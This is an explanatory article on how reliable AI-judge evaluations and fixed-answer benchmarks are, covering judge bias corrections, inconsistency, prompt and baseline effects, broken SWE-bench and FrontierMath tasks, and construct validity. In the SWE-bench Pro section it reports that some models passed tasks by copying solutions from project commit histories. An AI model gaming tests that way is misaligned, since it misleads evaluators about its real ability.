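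*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing old labels to save money is valid only if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for every model. A style bias would break that condition. For example, a team might have found that the judge recognised 90% of its old version's wins and 80% of its losses. The new version uses more bullet points, which the judge favours, so the judge recognises 95% of its wins but only 70% of its losses. If the new version's true win rate is 50%, the judge's verdicts give 62.5%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 61%, so almost all of the bias remains.

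Error rates do vary this much in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the same judge was wrong on 2.3% of items from a film catalogue and 21.8% from Amazon's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments using error rates from 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper assumes that the rates also apply to such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

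The formula also fails when there are too few labels or the judge is too weak. Its denominator, q_0 + q_1 − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses at random, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors. With only three labelled examples of one kind, three of the four corrected rates for the film catalogue came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a transaction assistant when human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula could not recover any of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes limiting the error rates to a plausible range during the calculation, which should help with impossible results but requires knowing the range.

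Human labels can also be wrong. The labelling form in the recommender study showed the judge's verdict, which tends to pull people towards it and makes the judge look more accurate than it is. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) calibrates a cheap judge's win rates in a related way, using labels from GPT-5 as the reference. This kind of correction can make the cheap judge agree with GPT-5, but it won't remove any bias they share.

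### What the correction costs in precision

A corrected win rate is less precise than the raw one, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. The table applies it to the example above, assuming 200 randomly chosen pairs with human labels and 805 others with only the judge's verdict.

| Estimate | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
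| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 60% | ±3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 57% | ±8 points |
| The 200 human labels, without the judge | 57% | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±5 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise, but its margin covers only sampling error. More prompts would narrow the margin, but the estimate would stay around 60%, which is the wrong value. The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the direct evidence they provide about the win rate.

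Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, takes the judge's win rate on the large set and adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled set. If the new version's win rate on the labelled set is 3 points lower with people than with the judge, the method subtracts 3 points. The best version of the method also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so in large samples the result is never less precise than the human labels alone.

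The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that the labels must come from the same comparison as the win rate. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the true win rate differs between the labelled sample and the test, while the older Rogan-Gladen formula stays correct as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The Rogan-Gladen formula therefore suits labels collected in advance. A team choosing between two specific versions is usually better off collecting fresh labels and using prediction-powered inference.

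Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Arena votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. The correction reduced the average bias for all six, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to distinguish two similar versions of an assistant.

They also worked out when the corrected judge beats the human labels alone. For two evenly matched models, the judge must be right on at least 85% of wins and 85% of losses, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tried reached the required accuracy on Arena data, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval's data, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached it. At 70% accuracy, roughly the agreement found for closely matched models, 200 labels used for the Rogan-Gladen correction would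 be worth only 38 ordinary human votes.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A better formula can't remove this limit entirely. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The conditions are:

- Each answer gets a yes-or-no score from people and from the judge.
- The people label a random sample of the prompts.
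- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever errors the judge makes.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds.

The last condition applies when an older, weaker model evaluates a new one. If the judge is worse at the task than the model it is judging, many of its disagreements with that model will be the judge's own mistakes, and identifying them requires human labels.

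The proof uses a more general result that doesn't need the last condition. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then n labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) labels. When ρ² is 0.5, as in the 60% example, this limit is 2n labels.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its choices helped a little, which is a point in favour of AlpacaEval's current scoring. For the strongest models, correcting each group of prompts separately also rarely gained more than a factor of two over human labels sampled from the same groups.

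The limit is looser where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could cut the labels needed by up to a factor of four. The limit also applies only to estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. A team can rely on a judge without labels, and some judges will rank its model versions correctly, but the team can't know whether its judge is one of them.

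For two evenly matched versions, the condition about the judge being weaker rarely holds, since the new version wins only about half the time and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general result still applies. If the judge's errors fall equally on both versions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, and the most that 200 human labels can be worth is:

| Judge's agreement with the labels | Value of 200 labels plus unlimited verdicts |
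|---|---|
| 60% | 208 labels |
| 70% | 238 labels |
| 85% | 392 labels |
| 96% | about 1,300 labels |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans on MT-Bench, excluding ties, would reduce the number of human labels needed by just under a factor of two, in line with the experiments. The best judges of 2026 reach about 96% on JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be correct, so they could replace most human checking on such questions. On preferences between similar models, where agreement is near 70%, they save about one label in six. Agreement is lower there partly because individual human votes on close pairs are noisy. Taking the majority of several votes on each pair would probably raise agreement, but each label would cost several times as much.

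## What changes when the judge, its prompt or the baseline changes

Human labels show how far a judge's win rate is from what people prefer. Without labels, a team can still check how stable the result is by keeping the models' answers fixed and rerunning the evaluation, either unchanged or with a different judge, prompt or baseline. Any change in the result then comes from the evaluation itself. Reruns show which differences between models are too small to rely on, but not which result is right.

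### How large a gap the prompts can detect

Even a perfectly consistent judge would produce a slightly different win rate on a different set of prompts. For yes-or-no verdicts on n prompts and a true win rate p, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

When a win rate is near 50%, its standard error is about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, 2.2 on Arena-Hard's 500 and 5.6 on MT-Bench's 80. (AlpacaEval's actual error is somewhat smaller because it uses probabilities.) A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so if a judge compares two versions of an assistant directly on 80 prompts, one has to win about 61% of the time before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

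Comparing two versions through a baseline adds error, because both win rates are uncertain. Using the same prompts for both versions removes much of this error. If a prompt suits the baseline so well that both versions lose, both win rates fall equally and the gap between them stays the same. Only prompts on which the two versions get different results affect the gap. If these are a share d of the n prompts, the standard error of the gap is about √(d / n).

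The table gives the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The last column applies if the two versions get the same result on 80% of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Standard error of one win rate | Gap needed, different prompts | Gap needed, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6.2 points | 3.9 points |
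| 80 | 5.6 points | 15.5 points | 9.8 points |

A real difference of this size would go undetected about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference must be about 1.4 times as large, or 4.4 points with 805 shared prompts. Shared prompts help only if a team calculates the difference prompt by prompt, rather than checking whether two error bars on a leaderboard overlap.

Differences between adjacent models on a leaderboard are often too small to detect. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ranked ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and four to six of the nine adjacent pairs were statistically indistinguishable. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so the problem would remain even if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same responses.

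### Running the same judge again

AI judges don't always give the same verdict when they judge the same pair of answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about 30% of pairs, but on another 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one.

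Taking a majority vote over several trials makes the verdict more stable. Averaged over easy and hard pairs, a single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and 11 trials 95%. The 15 least stable pairs needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Both judges are small OpenAI models, so another provider's judge may need more or fewer than 11 trials. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so position bias probably caused some of the changes in verdict.

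A team that needs only a win rate doesn't have to judge every pair 11 times, because the standard error from a single run already includes the judge's inconsistency. If two runs disagree on 20% of 500 yes-or-no verdicts, repeating the run endlessly would lower the standard error only from 2.2 points to about 1.7, while adding 500 new prompts would lower it to 1.6. Repeats help more when a team compares two nearly identical versions on the same prompts, because the difficulty of the prompts cancels out and most of the remaining error may come from the judge's inconsistency.

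Asking a judge the same question several times can't correct a mistake it makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested majority votes on LLMBar's labelled pairs. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. When one of its votes on a pair was wrong, the others nearly always were too.

Evaluators usually try to prevent inconsistent verdicts by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at zero the judge always takes the most probable one. Even so, repeated runs often give different verdicts. A likely reason is that hosted services process many users' requests together, which slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the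 judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

In Yagubyan's study, setting the temperature to zero reduced how often verdicts differed from the most common one, to an average of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% of its verdicts. All four ran on one cloud platform, so the differences may come partly from how the platform serves each model.

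Gemini's changes largely cancelled out. The same models filled the top places in all ten runs, and no model went from winning to losing against the baseline. The study's two Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. A team can check how stable its judge is by running the evaluation a few times on saved answers.

### Changing the baseline

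Win rates against a single baseline give a meaningful ranking only if the judge's preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Preferences can fail to be transitive if the judge applies different standards to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for its clearer explanation, B to C for having fewer errors, and C to A for being shorter. With B as the baseline, A would rank above C, although C would beat A in a direct comparison.

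Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare every pair of models within groups of three, showing the answers in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in both cases, and answer order strongly affected its verdicts.

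These figures overstate the problem because the researchers treated any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C with a probability of 52% each, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will prefer A to C with a probability of 54%. These preferences are consistent, but the researchers' rule would count them as two ties and a win, and therefore as non-transitive. Without the tie rule, GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitivity rate for the three close models falls from 8.5% to 2.9%, or 23 of the 805 instructions.

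The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions for 20 models, although they found one when they used a single verdict per pair in random order. Milder inconsistencies remained even when each pair was judged in both orders. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have done the same, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time.

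Small deviations like this can still change a ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same rank every time, and on average 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings. They conclude that rankings based on a fixed baseline are unreliable, but many exact ranks can change while most pairs of models stay in the same order. For example, swapping four pairs of neighbours would change the ranks of eight of the 20 models but leave 186 of the 190 pairs in the same order. The baseline therefore matters most for models that were already nearly level.

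A round-robin tournament removes the dependence on one baseline by comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, putting four more pairs of models in the right order. Adding length control to the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking had a much larger effect, correcting about 18 pairs. A tournament does not remove the judge's biases, since the same judge decides every match.

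A full tournament of 20 models requires 190 comparisons, instead of about 20 with a single baseline, and each comparison covers the full set of prompts. Xu and colleagues propose a smaller tournament in which a new model first meets a random opponent and then, after each match, the model with the closest rating that it hasn't yet faced. A new model needs only about five matches on a 20-model leaderboard, and the resulting rankings agree with Arena almost as well as those of a full tournament. A team choosing between two versions can have the judge compare them directly, which takes one run and no baseline.

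### Changing the judge's instructions

Benchmark designers writing a judge's prompt have to decide what the judge should look for, whether it should explain its verdict and how much to tell it about the task. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those verdicts might have changed even with the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

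Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, dealt with this by repeating every set-up unchanged. The study used 500 prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard, with fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and from the baseline, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 was the judge, at temperature zero and with a fixed version. Yorke combined three choices to make eight sets of instructions:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which cover qualities such as helpfulness and concision, or a set that put accuracy first.
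- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict.
- The prompt either said nothing about the task or described it as coding assistance, which was false for the 247 mathematics prompts.

The judge compared the two models' answers to each prompt in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to decide whether GPT-4.1 mini had won, lost or tied. The default set-up ran three times and the others twice, all on one day in October 2026. Scores range from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level.

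GPT-4.1 mini's score varied by about one point across three runs of the default set-up (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5), but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts between one run and another. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The changes largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

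The table shows the effect of changing the instructions. The last column subtracts the rate at which outcomes changed when the same set-up was rerun, averaged over the two set-ups.

| Change from the default set-up | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
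| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first and verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |

Putting accuracy first changed more outcomes than a rerun did but hardly changed the score. The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts that it misdescribed.

Asking the judge for only a verdict, without reasoning, made the largest difference. All four set-ups with reasoning put GPT-4.1 mini slightly ahead, with scores between 53.0 and 53.9, while all four without reasoning put it level or just behind, between 49.4 and 49.9. Most of the affected prompts became ties, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. A team could therefore have reported a small improvement or none, depending on whether it asked the judge for reasoning.

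Yorke cautions that the default verdict-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes. But the accuracy-first prompt never asked for a reference answer, and removing the reasoning lowered its score by a similar amount (3.5 points). The reasoning itself therefore seems to affect the score, though the study can't show whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

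The verdict-only set-ups were also much more repeatable, with 2% to 7% of outcomes changing on a rerun. That is no reason to prefer them, because a judge can be more consistent simply by calling more ties. A judge also needs to choose the better answer, and the default judge failed to do so on one programming prompt in an earlier run in May. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the question and o3-mini's passed them all, but the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. The accuracy-first judge chose o3-mini's program. When Yorke repeated the default set-up in August, the judge reversed its verdict. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

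Yorke chose two nearly level models, as two versions of an assistant usually are, which makes changes more likely than they would be between a strong model and a weak one. The effect on rank can also be larger than a one-point change suggests. When Yorke scored the three default runs against 27 other models with Arena-Hard's own method, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th.

### How far a verdict follows the stated criteria

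Changing the criteria may have moved the score so little because judges don't follow them closely. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges rate Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in the verdicts the five ratings explained.

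| Judge | Variation in verdicts not explained by the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

The researchers argue that rankings built on such verdicts can be largely noise. However, each judge was also instructed to consider how much each criterion should count in the given subject. A judge that did this perfectly might weight correctness more heavily in mathematics than in creative writing, so a single formula for all prompts would not explain some of its verdicts. The large differences between the four judges are still informative, because they all had the same instructions.

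Some of the unexplained variation may be systematic. For example, if a judge rated answers with a confident tone more highly on every run, the formula wouldn't account for this because tone isn't among the five criteria.

Ratings on most pairs of criteria also had a rank correlation above 0.93. This may be because good models are good at most things, but a halo effect, in which the rating on one criterion influences the others, could also produce the correlation.

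Once the individual verdicts were converted to Arena-Hard's final rankings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues say that the conversion hides the uncertainty in those verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would produce much of this smoothness anyway, as it did in Yorke's reruns. A smooth ranking is therefore good evidence that random errors have cancelled out, but it isn't evidence that the judge applied the criteria.

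### Replacing the judge

Yorke also kept Arena-Hard's default instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, about twice as many as a rerun of GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4.0 points. Each new judge ran only once, and Gemini ran with reasoning turned off, so these figures apply to the configurations tested more than to the models in general.

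A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of labelled judgments. They ran 18 tests between neighbouring sizes or releases. After correction for multiple testing, only two showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On LLMBar, this step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

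The best judge also depended on the dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM (a broad collection of answer pairs), and mimo-v2-pro on Arena votes. Even two equally accurate judges can rank the same assistants differently if they make different errors, so a team that upgrades its judge needs to check the ranking as well as the judge's accuracy.

### A tool for testing a judge

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that automates some of these checks. A team supplies its own judge, instructions and sample answers, and the tool creates altered copies of the answers. Some changes should not affect the score, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same facts. Others should reverse it, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the grading rules. The tool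 also gives the judge identical answers more than once, and a person can correct or reject the altered copies before the judge scores them.

Dev and colleagues tried four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. They used 10 to 16 samples per test, so one answer can move a result by 6 to 10 percentage points. The results are also hard to interpret because the tool compares the judge's score with an expected score, not with the judge's own earlier score. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score 35% to 52.5% of the time on average after layout changes. But they matched it 37.5% of the time on repeats of unaltered essays, so layout may not have caused most of the failures.

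A team using the tool should therefore also compare each altered answer's score with the original's. The published tests grade single answers, so they also need to be adapted for win rates. The team could alter one answer in each pair, count how often the winner changes, and compare that with how often it changes when the judge reruns the unaltered pairs.

### Which comparisons hold up

To test how well conclusions survive a change of judge, Ayyagari listed 15 expected results between pairs of models, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one, and checked them against every run. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them. Every judge contradicted the same two expectations, so those two may have been wrong. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges agreed on which models were broadly strong or weak but ranked 18%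 to 29% of the pairs in opposite orders. Some of the models' answers had been cut off at a length limit, which probably affected these figures.

Large gaps are therefore fairly reliable, and so are moderate ones when a team compares both versions on the same prompts with the same judge, instructions and baseline. A lead of three or four points may disappear with another reasonable set-up, as it did in Yorke's study. If such a lead would decide a release, the team should repeat the comparison with a judge from a different company and treat the versions as tied if the two judges disagree.

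Scores from different judges shouldn't be compared. In Ayyagari's study, average MT-Bench scores differed by about two points out of ten depending on the judge, twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original 2023 results. A model that scores 9 today therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scored 8 in 2023.

Keeping an old judge forever is a poor solution because providers withdraw old models, as happened to one of Ayyagari's planned judges during the study, and because an old judge may struggle with newer models' answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges on weaker, mostly older models' answers to difficult mathematics problems. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers in every case, so the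 drop wasn't only because better answers are harder to judge. These were small judges trained for the purpose, and a large general-purpose model may be affected less.

A team that saves every model version's answers can change judges and still compare new versions with old ones. It can have the new judge score the saved answers along with the latest ones, and compare only that judge's scores.

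## How reliable fixed-answer benchmarks and regression checks are

Fixed-answer benchmarks avoid most of the problems of AI judges. Tone and length shouldn't affect the mark, and the same reply normally gets the same mark. But the mark can be consistently wrong if the stored answer contains a mistake or the model saw the question during training. Audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of the questions in some leading benchmarks, including ones that experts had already checked.

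### Faulty tests and leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. Each task gives a model a real bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the code as it stood before the fix. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit solves the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. To select its 500 tasks, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three engineers on each.

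In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

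In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task asked for a program to read Python type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

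The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which were the most likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so faulty tests may explain much of the slowdown.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was missing from the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task came from.

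Contamination occurs when test questions or their solutions leak into training data. To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how many points of any model's score came from memorization, and OpenAI gave no estimate.

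A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), tried to measure the effect on two older programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. It found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap may exist because the kinds of problem that are common in training data are probably also easier.

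OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The leading pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the tasks (34.1%) broken, and AI agents under human supervision judged 200 (27.4%) broken in a separate review.

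These figures show that broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. A pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. The engineers criticized all but 482 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In some tasks, the tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. Models may also have remembered the solutions or looked them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

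Rescoring models on only the sound tasks would help, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its task-by-task labels for either benchmark.

### Wrong answers and saturation in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch has never published most of the problems, which makes contamination less likely than with SWE-bench. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of it. Epoch withholds some problems or solutions from OpenAI, and can compare a model's scores on those problems with its scores on the rest.

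Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, scored 52% on the shared group and 42% on the held-out group for the three easier tiers. On Tier 4, the hardest, it scored 25% on the shared problems and 55% on the held-out ones, which OpenAI hadn't seen. Neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing the two groups is a good way to look for contamination, but with only 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, the comparison there could detect only a very large effect.

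The answer key was a bigger problem. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed that 10% had errors. A later audit found errors in 42%. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that all models scored higher on the corrected benchmark, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore understated the models' abilities without greatly distorting comparisons between them.

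Errors in a multiple-choice test's answer key can distort comparisons between models. When the key is wrong on a four-option question, a model that guesses will be marked correct about a quarter of the time, while a model that gives the right answer will always be marked wrong. A new version of an assistant could therefore lose points on these questions because it has learned the right answers.

Expert review doesn't reliably catch such errors. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare the instructions, reference solutions and marking programs of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. The models found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task specified a heart recording sampled at 1,000 hertz, but its reference solution used a different file, sampled at 100 hertz. Another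 required drugs to be listed in a chemical notation, but its marking program searched for their ordinary names.

Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, on a second review. Five AI models together found 20 of the 24 faults behind those revisions, for less than $15. Some of the other problems that models flag will be false alarms, so an expert has to check them. A team that relies on a test for release decisions can still easily afford this kind of audit.

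FrontierMath also shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress.

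Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% corresponds to 37. This three-problem difference could easily be chance, and no future model can beat Astra by more than one problem.

A saturated test can still be useful in a regression check, because a score near the maximum has plenty of room to fall. But the test will miss many smaller losses. A model that is far better at arithmetic than the test requires could become noticeably worse and still answer every question correctly.

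### Right once or right every time

Most fixed-answer scores come from asking each question in one wording, often only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how far a high score of this kind shows that a model is dependable. Their 544 prompts are easy for people and come in groups of four closely related tasks. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

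The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. All five could solve every group of tasks at least some of the time, so they were failing tasks they were able to do.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The prompts were also unusually likely to cause errors, because the researchers began with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. Everyday questions of similar difficulty would probably produce fewer failures. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a team with a text-only assistant shouldn't assume a similar failure rate.

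The 85.8% figure combines changes of wording with plain repetition, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Scores can also depend on how a system is accessed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026) tested seven systems through both the programming interface that developers use and the chatbot that the public uses, running each test five times on each route. Scores from the programming interface didn't reliably carry over to the chatbot. Missing answers can't explain the mismatch, because 99.9% of the replies contained an answer that could be extracted. Chatbots usually add instructions of their own, which may be part of the reason. A team should test the assistant as users will meet it, with the same hidden instructions and settings.

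### Whether a test measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark with a correct answer key and no contamination can still measure something narrower than its name suggests. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their test measured what they said it did.

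These percentages depend on judgment, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52. The review also ends with papers from 2024, but its main criticism applies to many tests still in use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain.

Benchmark questions that are easy to obtain can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. SWE-bench Verified is similarly limited because it tests repairs to 12 Python projects, which are a small part of software engineering.

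GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where each problem has a known answer that a program can check. A newer part of FrontierMath requires full, computer-checked proofs for open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 量子位 reports that Astra solved two of 68. The open problems are also harder, since no person had solved them, so the kind of task doesn't fully explain the difference. Still, it would be misleading to summarize the Tier 4 score as "97.6% on research mathematics".

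One way to test a benchmark's validity is to check whether its scores correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks. A team can do a smaller version with its own saved results. If its "reasoning" score rises only when its general knowledge score does, the team should be careful about reporting two separate improvements.

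### Setting up a regression check

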